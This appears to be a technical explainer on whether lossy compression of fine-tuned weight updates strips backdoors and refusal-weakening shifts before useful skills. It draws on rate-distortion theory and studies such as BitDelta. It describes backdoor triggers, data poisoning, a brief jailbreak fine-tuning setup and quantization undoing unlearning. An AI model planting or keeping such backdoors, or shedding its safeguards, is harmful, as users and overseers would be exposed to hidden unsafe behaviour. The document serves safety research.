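# Does Lossy Compression of Weight Updates Remove Narrow Harmful Behaviours First?

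## What it means to compress a weight update

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. What it has learned sits in its weights, billions of numbers laid out in matrices. Developers usually train such a model in two stages. Pretraining on an enormous body of text produces a base model. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of examples picked for some purpose, such as following instructions or solving maths problems. Fine-tuning moves the weights, mostly by small amounts, and the difference between the new weights and the old ones is the weight update, also known as the delta:

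ΔW = W_fine − W_base

Adding the update back to the base model restores the fine-tuned model exactly. A lossy compressed copy of the update takes up less storage, and adding it instead gives a model close to the fine-tuned one. A company that serves thousands of fine-tuned versions of one base model can therefore save a lot of storage by keeping compressed copies of the updates.

What compression removes from a weight update matters for safety, because fine-tuning can teach harmful behaviours along with useful skills. A model may learn a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a secret cue, or it may become less likely to refuse dangerous requests. If compression removed these behaviours before the useful skills, a routine way of saving memory would also be a defence. Losing the skills first would make the model less useful without making it safer.

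### Updates and adapters

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the update is as large as the model. For GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, put one fine-tuned copy at 350 GB and a hundred of them at 35 TB. Their alternative, low-rank adaptation, freezes the base and learns the update to each matrix as a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

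If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of the 16.8 million that full fine-tuning would adjust. The thin matrices together form an adapter, which is stored in a separate file from the base. With adapters of 35 MB each, the hundred versions of GPT-3 fit in about 354 GB, nearly all of which is the shared base. One server can also hold many adapters in memory and answer requests for all of them at once. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* lists this among the reasons for the method's popularity.

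Adapters differ from full updates in more than size, so a result about compressing one may not hold for the other. Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters match full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, but fall behind when the data exceed what the adapter can hold. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two kinds of training leave weight matrices with very different internal structure.

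### Fewer bits, fewer entries, fewer directions

*D-QRELO* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods for compressing an update into quantization, pruning and low-rank approximation. Quantization stores each value in fewer bits. A weight commonly takes up 16 bits, and a quantizer replaces it with the nearest of a few permitted values, which takes up four, two or one.

Pruning sets some of the update's entries to zero. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) introduced a simple version, DARE, which zeroes a random share p of the entries and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). At p = 0.9, each remaining entry grows tenfold, which keeps the update's average effect the same. Models performed about as well as the originals even after DARE zeroed 90% or 99% of the entries.

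Low-rank approximation uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each with a strength called its singular value. For a weight update, these pieces are its singular directions. Keeping only the strongest few gives the closest possible matrix of that rank, with a squared error equal to the sum of the squared strengths discarded. The methods can also be combined, as when Li and colleagues code the update at one bit per entry and then store the strongest directions of the remaining error.

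The common measure of compression is the rate, the number of bits per stored value. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, storing 128 singular directions at 16 bits per number takes exactly as much space as storing every entry at one bit. Comparing studies by "one bit" can mislead, though, when one compresses full updates and another compresses adapters. A rank-16 adapter at one bit per adapter value takes up less than a hundredth of the space of a full update at one bit per entry, because the adapter has far fewer values.

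### BitDelta, step by step

The best-known one-bit method, and the one behind much of the safety evidence, comes from Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*. It handles each weight matrix separately. It subtracts the base weights from the fine-tuned weights and keeps only the sign of each entry of the difference, plus or minus. Then it computes a single scale α for the whole matrix, the mean absolute value of the entries:

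α = (1/nm) Σ |Δᵢⱼ|

where n and m are the numbers of rows and columns. The compressed update is α times the signs. The mean is the right starting choice because it minimises the squared error, Σ(|Δᵢⱼ| − α)².

Suppose an update has the entries 0.03, −0.01, 0.02 and −0.02. Their absolute values average 0.02, so α is 0.02 and the compressed update is 0.02, −0.02, 0.02, −0.02. The largest entry shrinks by a third, and the smallest doubles in size. One-bit coding does not delete small entries, so any effect it has on rare behaviours must come about in some other way. It can even change weights that fine-tuning left untouched, because the sign rule assigns a minus to entries of zero.

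The last step tunes the scales to bring the compressed model's logits, the raw scores it gives to each possible next token, closer to those of the fine-tuned model on 800 short passages of generic web text. The signs stay fixed, so each matrix has only one number to adjust, and Liu, Xiao and colleagues could finish even a 70-billion-parameter model in about ten minutes. The stored update for Meta's Llama 2-7B takes up 1.24 GB, compared with 13.48 GB for the model itself. Repeating the procedure on the remaining error makes the copy more accurate and adds another bit per weight each time.

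### Compressing the whole model is a different operation

Most of the quantized models that people download were made by whole-model compression, which rounds all the weights after the update has been merged into the base, rather than compressing the update separately. The base weights determine how coarse the rounding is, and the update is usually much smaller than they are.

Rounding a whole model can undo machine unlearning, which fine-tunes a model to forget chosen material. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that models unlearned by methods that also protect general usefulness retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average, and 83% after the whole model was rounded to 4 bits. They argue that this happens because most weights round to the same values before and after unlearning. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026)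 found that unlearning changed the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 by about 0.00003 on average, while neighbouring 4-bit values lay about 0.27 apart. Even the largest change, 0.0165, could move a weight to a different 4-bit value only if the weight was already near a rounding boundary.

The account is probably incomplete, though its main point stands. Zhang and colleagues found that 8-bit rounding left the forgetting almost intact, yet by Mishra and Mehreen's figures an 8-bit step would still be several hundred times the average change. Practical quantizers often set a separate, finer step for each small block of weights, which may partly explain the discrepancy.

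Update compression has no such problem of scale. BitDelta takes α from the update itself, so an update a thousand times smaller gets a scale a thousand times smaller and keeps the same proportions. The base also stays at full precision, whereas whole-model rounding damages it too. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on news articles, 4-bit rounding lowered the original model's score from 55.2 to 48.2 on material it was meant to keep. So if a skill declines after whole-model compression, the cause may be the coarser base rather than the update. Unlearning updates are also small by design, because developers use low learning rates to avoid collateral damage, so the fact that 4-bit rounding erases them is weak evidence about what it would do to a backdoor, and even weaker evidence about what BitDelta would do.

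### The behaviours in question

A backdoor is a behaviour trained to appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. Without the trigger, the model acts normally. In *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) distinguish targeted backdoors, which make the model produce a fixed identifying text, from harmful backdoors, which switch off its refusals.

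A jailbreak-enabling shift weakens refusals in general, needs no trigger and takes very little data. Liu, Sun and colleagues set out to produce one with 100 harmful demonstrations and, separately, with ten harmless instructions under a prompt that renamed the model an "Absolutely Obedient Agent".

The usual measure for both is the attack success rate, the percentage of test prompts on which the unwanted behaviour appears. For harmful answers, this rate depends on a cut-off. In the study just described, a GPT-4 judge scores each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and any score above 3 counts as a success. A response whose score drops from 4 to 3 is therefore no longer counted, although the model may have changed only slightly. A broad skill, by contrast, is an ability that helps with a large share of the inputs a model is meant for, such as arithmetic in a maths model.

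Discussions of compression tend to run together four properties that a behaviour can have separately.

A behaviour is *narrow* if it appears on a small fraction of the inputs a model receives in use. Such a behaviour can still be common in training, rest on general rules and do no harm, as when a model learns to fill in an obscure tax form from thousands of varied examples.

*Rare in training* describes the data. A few dozen examples among a hundred thousand could teach a model to end its replies with a short summary, a behaviour that is harmless, needs no stored text and appears on all kinds of prompts. A model can also learn strongly from rare examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models on 6 to 260 billion tokens and found that the number of malicious documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed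 nearly constant, even though those documents were a far smaller share of the largest datasets.

*Memorised* describes how the model holds the content. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measures memorisation as the number of bits a trained model saves in encoding a sequence, compared with a model that knows nothing about that sequence. The test strings were 64 tokens long, with each token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each string contained 704 bits and had no pattern to learn. Adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits of this material per trainable parameter, so an adapter filled to that level must lose some of it when compressed to one bit per parameter. Ordinary fine-tuning need not fill an adapter, and memorised content need not be rare or narrow. For example, a legal disclaimer that a model reproduces word for word after every answer is memorised, but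 it is common in training, broad in use and harmless.

*Harmful* describes only a behaviour's consequences. A model fine-tuned entirely on insults will insult everyone, including people whose messages resemble nothing in its training data, so its behaviour is harmful but has none of the other three properties.

Real cases mix these properties. A harmful backdoor is narrow but not necessarily rare in training, because an attacker who controls the dataset can put the trigger in half the examples. It is less clear whether the backdoor is memorised, since the trigger has to work on prompts the model has never seen. A shift that enables jailbreaks is narrow in ordinary traffic, where few requests are for anything dangerous, but broad on a safety test, where all of them are.

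### Retention and preferential loss

To tell whether compression hits harm harder than skill, one needs a common scale for both. Retention provides it:

retention = (score after compression − base score) / (uncompressed score − base score)

A value of 0 means the behaviour has returned to its level in the base model, and 1 means the whole change survived. Values below 0 or above 1 are possible. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (David, Caillon and Allauzen, 2026) uses the same ratio, but with the model's prediction loss on unseen examples instead of a score.

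They also show why it is necessary to measure behaviour, not just error in the weights. Near one bit per adapter value, they compared a plain quantizer with one designed to minimise weight error. The optimised quantizer had a slightly lower relative error, 0.54 against 0.56, but kept only 3% of the fine-tuning gain on a set of maths problems, compared with 86% for the plain one. It had saved bits by dropping rows of the adapter whose removal added little numerical error but turned out to matter for performance.

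Liu, Xiao and colleagues published scores for the chat version of Llama 2-7B that serve as a worked example. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems. The retention columns are calculated from the scores.

| Stored form of the update | TruthfulQA | Retention | GSM8K | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.96 | 0 | 13.57 | 0 |
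| Uncompressed | 45.32 | 1 | 22.74 | 1 |
| One bit, scales not tuned | 41.10 | 0.34 | 18.27 | 0.51 |
| One bit, scales tuned | 44.95 | 0.94 | 20.24 | 0.73 |
| 128 singular directions | 43.90 | 0.78 | 17.82 | 0.46 |
| 16 singular directions | 42.57 | 0.57 | 7.13 | −0.70 |

Neither maths nor truthfulness is harmful, but which fades first still depends on the compression method. Truthfulness survives better in every compressed row except with untuned one-bit scales, where maths does. Some of this is surely noise. Fine-tuning added only about six points on one test and nine on the other, so a one-point change in score moves retention by 0.11 to 0.16.

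Compression can remove much more of what a model learned when the fine-tuning was heavier. Li and colleagues tested a maths model whose GSM8K score had risen from 5.45 to 88.93 with fine-tuning. One-bit coding of the update reduced the score to 39.19, keeping 0.40 of the gain. They label this result BitDelta, but its scores are identical to those in their plain one-bit row, which suggests that they left out BitDelta's scale tuning. Their own method kept 0.95 of the gain at twice the bit rate.

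Preferential loss means that, at the same rate, the harmful behaviour has lower retention than a useful skill learned in the same update. Suppose that fine-tuning raises a backdoor's attack success rate from 0 to 95% and a coding score from 20 to 60, and that compressing the update lowers them to 38% and 52. Retention is 0.4 for the backdoor and 0.8 for coding, so the loss is preferential. If the coding score had fallen to 36, retention would be 0.4 for both, and the loss would not be preferential.

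The harmful behaviour and the benign skill it is compared with must both come from the same update. Compressing the update leaves the base model intact, so whatever the base could already do will survive. Deleting the whole update would remove every backdoor it contained and preserve the base model's general knowledge, but the removal would not be selective. Liu, Xiao and colleagues note of their own results that one cannot tell whether the method or the base is responsible when the base is already strong on a task. For example, fine-tuning had lowered the GSM8K score of an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B from 37.76 to 32.75, and one-bit coding with untuned scales raised it to 38.82. The maths ability behind the higher score was already in the base. A fair test of preferential loss therefore needs a skill on which the base does poorly and the uncompressed fine-tune does well.

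There are three main views on what such a test should find. The first is that a tight bit budget preserves what helps on most of the training data, so rarely used behaviours, including harmful ones, are lost first. The second is that coarse coding mainly shrinks the whole update and moves the model back towards its base, so harmful behaviours and skills fade together unless one needs more of the update than the other. The third is that a backdoor or a general weakening of refusals amounts to a short rule that takes few bits to encode, so it will outlast skills that take many more.

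## The argument that rare behaviours are dropped first

The first view is based on the idea that average error stays lowest if compression discards whatever matters on the fewest inputs. MP3 files similarly save space by leaving out frequencies that people usually cannot hear. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argue that training a language model is a form of lossy compression that retains only the information relevant to the training objective. Compressing the update afterwards would then continue the same process, and a behaviour that almost nobody triggers would be among the first to be lost. However, they measured a model's internal representations of text rather than the coding of its weights, so their results support the argument only by analogy.

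For simple models, the intuition is a theorem.

### How an optimal code allocates bits

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon introduced, concerns the smallest number of bits that can describe a signal to within a given average error. If W is the signal and Ŵ its reconstruction, the rate-distortion function is

R(D) = min I(W; Ŵ), over all reconstructions with average distortion at most D

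where I, the mutual information, measures in bits how much the reconstruction reveals about the signal. Take a single number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and variance σ², and let the distortion be the squared error. The function is then

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) if D < σ², and 0 otherwise.

Each extra bit cuts the squared error to a quarter. If the permitted error is as large as the variance, the best code sends nothing and the decoder fills in a zero.

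Reverse water-filling divides one bit budget among independent Gaussian components so that total error is lowest. It uses a single threshold, the water level μ. A component with variance λ above μ gets ½ log₂(λ/μ) bits, which reduces its error to μ. A component with variance below μ gets no bits, so its error is its whole variance. This allocation minimises total error because a small increase in a component's rate reduces its error in proportion to the error that remains. Bits should therefore go to whichever component has the largest remaining error, until those errors are equal. A component whose variance is smaller than that common error never receives any. In the derivation in *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026), a stricter limit on distortion lowers the water level, and progressively weaker components start to receive bits.

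Gao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Rate Distortion For Model Compression*, extended the theory from signals to models. A linear model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, so an error in one weight does damage only when the matching input is active. The average damage over inputs is the mean square of that input times the squared error in the weight. Water-filling therefore compares the water level with each component's importance, which is the mean square of its input times the variance of its weight. Gao and colleagues proved that, for a linear model with Gaussian weights and uncorrelated inputs, no compressor can beat this weighted form of water-filling and some compressor can match it.

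A weight's importance is proportional to the mean square of its input. If an input is active one time in a thousand, its mean square is a thousand times smaller than if it were always active at the same strength, and so is the importance of its weight. In update compression, a component that is allocated no bits keeps its base-model value, so a behaviour that depends only on that component would have a retention of 0.

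### A skill and a backdoor under one budget

Suppose an update has two independent components. One carries a skill that every input uses, with an importance of 1. The other carries a backdoor, with an importance of 4 on triggered inputs and 0 on all others. One input in 1,000 contains the trigger, so the backdoor's average importance is 0.004. With a water level of 0.01, the skill gets ½ log₂(1/0.01) = 3.32 bits. The backdoor's average importance is below that level, so it gets no bits, even though it matters four times as much as the skill on triggered inputs.

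The result reverses if only triggered inputs count. The backdoor's importance is then 4, and at the same water level it gets ½ log₂(4/0.01) = 4.32 bits. Coding both components at that level takes 7.64 bits in total. If the budget stays at 3.32 bits, the water level rises to 0.2, and the backdoor still gets the larger share.

| Errors that count | Water level | Bits for the skill | Bits for the backdoor |
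|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 0.01 | 3.32 | 0 |
| Triggered inputs only | 0.01 | 3.32 | 4.32 |
| Triggered inputs only, same total budget as the first row | 0.2 | 1.16 | 2.16 |

The prediction therefore depends on which inputs the error is measured on. A company compressing for its ordinary users has reason to average over all its traffic, while an attacker, or an auditor looking for the backdoor, cares about the triggered inputs.

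Even when all inputs are counted, the backdoor is not always dropped. If the trigger appeared in more than one input in 400, the backdoor would be above the water level in the first row. A higher bit rate would also preserve it. The backdoor starts to receive bits once the water level falls below 0.004, when the skill has 3.98 bits. At a level of 0.001, the backdoor has a full bit and has lost only a quarter of its variance. Preferential loss should therefore appear in a band of low rates and fade above it. The calculation also doesn't depend on whether a behaviour is harmful. A useful skill needed for one request in a thousand, such as first-aid advice for a rare poisoning, would be lost in the same way.

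The example also gives the backdoor its own component. Water-filling drops components, and a behaviour disappears with them only if no part of it lies in the components that are kept. If half of the backdoor's effect came from the component that carries the skill, that half would lose about 1% of its variance, the same as the skill.

### Which errors compression methods minimise

The argument holds only if the code minimises output error averaged over the inputs a model receives. Many codes minimise something else. Rounding each weight to the nearest permitted value minimises each weight's squared error separately, as Conzelmann and Bamler (2025) explain in *Reducing Storage of Pretrained Neural Networks by Rate-Constrained Quantization and Entropy Coding*. How often inputs use a weight affects neither this rounding nor BitDelta's starting scale. Keeping only the strongest singular directions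 drops whole components, but it ranks them by their size in the weights, not by how often inputs use them.

A code of this kind could even favour the backdoor. Suppose the backdoor's input, when present, is as strong as the skill's. Its importance of 4 must then come from a weight variance four times the skill's. Water-filling on weight error alone would give the backdoor 4.32 bits and the skill 3.32, the same as if only triggered inputs counted.

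GPTQ, a popular method for whole-model compression, comes closer to what the argument requires. It minimises the error in each layer's output,

‖WX − ŴX‖²

where X holds the layer's inputs on a sample of text known as calibration data. A secret trigger will almost never turn up in a few hundred passages of ordinary text. Its frequency in the sample is then zero rather than one in a thousand, so a component that responds only to the trigger has no importance at all, and an optimal code would give it no bits at any rate. This makes the case for preferential loss stronger than the worked example did.

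GPTQ, however, does not allocate bits in that way. Lifar, Savkin and colleagues (2026) report in *WaterSIC* that, as far as they know, every earlier algorithm used one rate for all columns of a weight matrix, contrary to the water-filling rule. One practical difficulty is that classical water-filling works along the directions in which the inputs vary most, and describing those directions to the decoder takes a matrix about as large as the weights.

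With equal rates, a component that the calibration text never uses still gets its share of bits, but it may end up with a disproportionate amount of noise. After GPTQ rounds a weight, it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to cancel the error on the calibration inputs. The remaining error lies mostly in directions in which those inputs vary little, and a backdoor's trigger may depend on those directions. Whether the noise would disable the backdoor depends on how much the backdoor tolerates, which the theory does not determine.

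Even a nearly optimal code need not have a sharp cut-off. *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II* (Ordentlich and Polyanskiy, 2026) describes a scheme that comes within 0.11 bits per weight of water-filling, although its decoder has no information about the inputs. For equally large weights, a component of importance λ effectively gets ½ log₂(1 + λT) bits, where T grows with the budget. An unimportant component therefore gets few bits, but never zero. If T is 99, a component of importance 1 ends with an error of 0.01, as in the worked example, while one of importance 0.004 gets about 0.24 bits, which reduces its error by 28%. Under such a code, rare behaviours would fade early without disappearing.

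Some recent methods allocate bits unequally. *Radio* (Young, 2025) gives each group of weights half the base-2 logarithm of a ratio, limited to between zero and eight bits. The ratio grows with the variance of the weights and with the sensitivity of the model's output to them on calibration text. WaterSIC sets a separate rate for each column, and Lifar and colleagues report that it gives the best results to date for Llama and Qwen models at every rate from 1 to 4 bits. Both methods compress whole models rather than updates. An update coder that allocated bits in the same way would be the fairest test of the argument, although it could delete a backdoor completely only if the backdoor occupied whole groups or columns that nothing else used.

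The methods people use on updates follow the theory less closely. BitDelta gives every entry one bit, so it cannot give one entry zero bits and another three, and its calibration adjusts only the scales. Liu and colleagues found that the choice of calibration text made little difference. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025) replaces BitDelta's single scale per matrix with one for each row or column, also fitted to a small sample of generic web text. More scales give the calibration text more influence, but each sign still keeps its one bit. If the sample contains no trigger, a scale that affected only triggered outputs would not change the calibration error, so the tuning would leave it at its starting value. This kind of tuning therefore has no particular tendency to remove the backdoor when the trigger is missing from the sample.

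### Lower weight error can mean less of the skill

The difference between these objectives matters more if weight error does not track behaviour closely. David and colleagues found strong evidence that it does not when they compared a plain code with one that minimises weight error. Further runs with the same Mistral-7B adapters, which added 61.5 points on GSM8K before compression, isolate the cause.

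| Code | Bits per value | Relative weight error | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimises weight error, may drop rows | 0.98 | 0.537 | 2.6% |
| Minimises weight error, keeps every row | 1.03 | 0.561 | 85.9% |
| Plain one-bit code | 1.02 | 0.563 | 85.7% |
| Coarser code that allows exact zeros | 0.63 | 0.881 | 61.1% |

Preventing the optimised code from dropping rows raised its weight error slightly but restored almost everything it had lost. The coarser code had by far the largest weight error but still kept most of the gain.

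The code in the first row followed the logic of water-filling by giving no bits to the rows that contributed least to its measure of error. The model lost the broad skill that the training had aimed at, and no rare behaviour was involved. Squared weight error counts errors in all directions equally, which is right only if the model's behaviour is equally sensitive to all of them.

The damage also depends on which layers lose precision. David and colleagues lowered the precision in the early, middle or late third of the layers while holding the total size constant, and lowering it in the last third consistently did the most damage. The adapters changed the weights by about the same amount at every depth, but the effect of those changes on the model's internal activity grew towards the final layers.

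These results count against the version of the argument based on weight error. They leave open the version based on average output error, since measuring output might have shown that the dropped rows were important. They also show that it is risky to predict what a code will remove by looking at which parts of an update are small.

### Where the quadratic approximation breaks down

Water-filling assumes that the cost of an error grows with its square. For a linear model with squared output error, this is exact. For a neural network, it is an approximation that holds near the original weights. If e is the compression error in an adapter, the change in the loss on some set of test inputs is

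ΔL ≈ gᵀe + ½ eᵀHe

where g is the slope of that loss at the trained adapter and H its curvature. The water-filling picture keeps only the second term. That is reasonable if the slope is close to zero and the error is small.

Neither condition can be assumed here. Training on poisoned data (data that contain the attacker's examples) pushes the slope of the loss towards zero on the mixture of clean and triggered examples, but the slope may not be zero on either kind alone. A test of whether compression removes the triggered behaviour first compares the losses on the two kinds separately. The compression error can also be large. With the plain one-bit code in the table above, it was more than half as large as the adapter itself. David and colleagues used the expansion to predict the damage from compression, and their predictions were close above one bit per value but wrong in size and even in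 sign below it.

This is a problem for the argument, which depends on low rates. At high rates the approximation holds, but the water level has usually fallen below most components, so most of them get some bits. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy's high-rate formulas assume a level below every component. An ideal code would still omit a backdoor that makes no difference on the calibration inputs, however many bits were available. For behaviours that are merely rare, the theory predicts deletion mainly at rates where its approximation no longer holds.

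Attack success rate is a further complication because it counts how often an output crosses a threshold. A triggered response can lose much of its numerical strength and still be the model's most likely output, so a large squared error on triggered inputs does not necessarily mean a large fall in attack success.

### What bounds on average error leave open

Learning theory also offers some support for the idea that compression removes whatever is peculiar to a few training examples and keeps what generalises, because models with short descriptions tend to perform well on new data. For linear regression, *Information-Theoretic Understanding of Population Risk Improvement with Model Compression* (2019) shows that compression can narrow the gap between training error and error on new data, while raising the training error itself. However, the compressor in that analysis requires the ideal weights,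 which nobody knows in practice.

The best-known results are compression-based generalization bounds. *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018) considers a trained classifier that can be replaced by a compressed one with nearly the same outputs on the training data. If the compressed classifier has q parameters with r possible values each, and there are m training examples, its error on new data exceeds the original's training error (counting near misses as errors) by at most a term of order √(q log r / m). The guarantee covers the compressed classifier and not necessarily the original. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes the same limitation in later bounds. This limitation doesn't matter here because the compressed model is the one in use. Arora and colleagues also allow the compressed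 classifier to be described by its difference from a starting point fixed before training, which is close to compressing an update to a known base.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, begin from a simple version of the idea. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((log|H| + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here R̂(h) is the model's error rate on n training examples, R(h) is its average error rate on new data from the same source, and |H| is the number of models the code can describe. A 10,000-bit code can describe 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ models. With a million examples and δ at 5%, the last term is 0.059, so the average error on new data is at most 5.9 percentage points above the training error.

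Suppose that one input in 1,000 contains a trigger and that the model responds badly to every triggered input. This raises its average error by 0.1 points. A guarantee that allows 5.9 points can hold whether the backdoor always fires or never does. Shrinking the last term to 0.1 points would take about 3.5 billion examples with the same code, and even then the bound would only just begin to constrain behaviour on triggered inputs.

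Bounds for real networks are looser still. Lotfi and colleagues obtained error bounds of 11.6% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 58.2% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Using part of the training data to choose the code's starting assumptions lowered these to 1.4% and 16.6%. Even 1.4% is 14 times the most that a trigger present in one input in a thousand could add to the error. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) extends the approach to language models by compressing them to 4 bits per weight, and *Requential Coding* (2026) obtains tighter bounds that improve as the models grow. These bounds also limit an average, taken over the tokens of a text.

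Compressed updates are far too large for the simple bound to be useful. BitDelta's 1.24 GB file for Llama 2-7B contains about ten billion bits. With 100,000 fine-tuning examples, the last term of the bound would be about 185, even though an error rate cannot exceed 1.

Even a tighter bound would not help, because these guarantees apply only to new data from the same source as the training data. In a poisoned training set, the "correct" response to a triggered prompt is the one the attacker wrote. New data from that source would contain triggered prompts in the same proportion and count the attacker's responses as correct, so low error would mean that the backdoor works. A test that counts refusals as correct draws on a different source, so the guarantee does not cover it.

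## The argument that compression only returns the model towards its base

A simpler account leaves frequency out altogether. On this view, coarse coding acts mainly like multiplying the whole update by some number c below 1, which puts the compressed model part of the way back from the fine-tune to the base:

W_compressed ≈ W_base + c ΔW

If compression leaves a share c of the update, it removes only the behaviours that need more than c, regardless of whether they are rare, memorised or harmful.

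### The shrink factor

The shrink factor measures how much of the original update remains, along its own direction, after coding. David and colleagues define it as

γ = ⟨Δ̂, Δ⟩ / ‖Δ‖²

where Δ is the original update and Δ̂ the coded one. The top is their inner product (multiply matching entries and add up the results), and the bottom is the sum of the original's squared entries. A perfect copy has a shrink factor of 1, and deleting the update gives 0.

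For one-bit sign coding, the factor follows from the definition. Each coded entry is α times the sign of Δᵢ, where α is the mean absolute value. Multiplying it by Δᵢ gives α|Δᵢ|, and over N entries these products add up to α × Nα, or Nα². The sum of squares on the bottom is N times the mean square. The N cancels, which leaves

γ = (mean of |Δᵢ|)² / (mean of Δᵢ²)

The four-entry update used earlier to illustrate BitDelta has a mean absolute value of 0.02 and a mean square of 0.00045, so its shrink factor is 0.89. For Gaussian entries with standard deviation σ, the mean absolute value is σ√(2/π) and the mean square is σ², so the factor is 2/π, or about 0.64. The factor would be 1 if all entries had the same size, and it falls as their sizes become more unequal.

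However, compression adds noise as well as shortening the update. The coded update equals γΔ plus a remainder at right angles to Δ, and with Gaussian entries that remainder is about three-quarters as long as γΔ. The argument rests on the assumption that this noise matters much less than its length suggests. There is some reason to think so, because a layer's output adds up thousands of entries, and errors of random sign partly cancel while contributions that point the same way do not. But the assumption can't be exactly right, since David and colleagues found in matched-norm controls on corrupted adapters that coarse coding had a small effect beyond shrinkage.

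Other methods shrink the update differently. DARE enlarges the entries it keeps, so its shrink factor stays close to 1, but when it zeroes 90% of entries, the noise it adds is three times as long as the update. For a code that keeps only the strongest singular directions, the shrink factor is the share of the total squared singular values that it keeps. An adapter's update shrinks twice if the code handles its two thin matrices separately. If each matrix has a shrink factor of 0.64 and their errors are unrelated, the product's shrink factor is about 0.41. BitDelta's tuning step can also change the factor, because a larger α lengthens the coded update.

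### Two behaviours that need different shares of the update

Suppose a maths skill that half of all users rely on appears only when at least 80% of the update is present, while a backdoor whose trigger turns up once in a million prompts needs just 30%. One-bit coding with a shrink factor of 0.64 removes the skill and keeps the backdoor. Water-filling would do the opposite. If the two thresholds were swapped, one-bit coding would remove the backdoor and keep the skill. The backdoor would be lost preferentially, but because of its higher threshold rather than its rarity.

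A higher bit rate moves the cut-off. Coding the remaining error with a second bit raises the shrink factor for Gaussian entries to about 0.81, which is just enough to bring back the behaviour that needs 80%.

Some real behaviours have a threshold of this kind. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) describes a correction to the weights that restores refusals in a Llama 2 chat model whose fine-tuning data included 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate dropped sharply once the scale of the correction passed 0.8, and above 1.2 the model began to refuse harmless requests too. If compression shrank the correction to a scale of 0.64, it would probably fail, so compression can remove safeguards as well as harmful behaviours.

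Other behaviours fade gradually. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025), a Llama 3.1-8B model's helpfulness and harmlessness changed smoothly as the scale of the corresponding update rose from 0 to 1. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) reports the same for grade-school maths, even after long fine-tuning.

Very large updates can break the pattern. *Task Vector Descent* also covers the step from the general Qwen2.5-7B model to its coding version, which involved far more training than an ordinary fine-tune. On a test of short Python programs, the general model scored 63.4% and the coding version 68.8%, but a model 40% of the way between them scored 18.2%. On unrelated tasks, the intermediate model scored 43.8%, while the other two scored above 65%. Moving such a model back towards its base would badly damage it before restoring anything like the base's behaviour.

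### Predicting the rate from the scale

David and colleagues turned the idea into a rule for how many bits a fine-tune needs. They look for the lowest rate that keeps 90% of the improvement on unseen examples, which they call R*(0.90). To go below one bit per value, they drop some of the adapter's rank directions and store the rest at one bit. Keeping a share p of the directions takes about p bits per original value and affects behaviour about as much as multiplying the uncompressed update by pγ, where γ is the shrink factor at one bit.

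Let s₉₀ be the smallest scale at which the uncompressed update still delivers 90% of its improvement. The code reaches that scale when pγ equals s₉₀, so

R*(0.90) ≈ s₉₀ / γ

An update that still works at 0.3 of its full size and has a shrink factor of 0.5 would need about 0.6 bits per value. David and colleagues found s₉₀ by running the uncompressed update at five scales on 64 examples. The shrink factor is calculated directly from the weights, and the rule has no coefficient to fit.

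They fixed the rule using six adapters from two base models, then compared its estimates with the measured rates of 42 checkpoints from five other models. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.068 bits per value, which is small compared with the differences between models. Keeping 90% of what each model learned from the same maths data took 0.41 bits per value on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

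The test was retrospective, though. David and colleagues had already measured all 42 rates when they formulated the rule, and they describe it as an approximation that still needs testing on new data. The rule's error on those checkpoints was also not much lower than the best alternative predictor's error of 0.076. Its advantage was clearer on 58 archived adapters trained on 34 datasets, with an error of 0.105 against 0.177.

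The rule also applies to only one kind of code, and its derivation stops at one bit per value because p cannot exceed 1. An average shrink factor can also hide large differences in how a code treats different parts of the update. The code that dropped whole rows lost nearly all of its maths gain, even though its weight error was slightly lower than that of the plain one-bit code. If both codes used the best available scale, the lower error means a higher shrink factor, so the row-dropping code should have done better if the shrink factor were a reliable guide.

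Under the rule, both behaviours in an update have the same γ and differ only in s₉₀, so s₉₀ determines which is lost first. If γ is 0.6, a backdoor that keeps 90% of its strength at a scale of 0.3 needs 0.5 bits per value, while a skill that needs a scale of 0.6 to do the same needs 1 bit. Anyone with the uncompressed adapter could measure the two scales and predict which behaviour would be lost first, without compressing anything. David and colleagues tested only one gain per adapter, so this prediction is an extrapolation.

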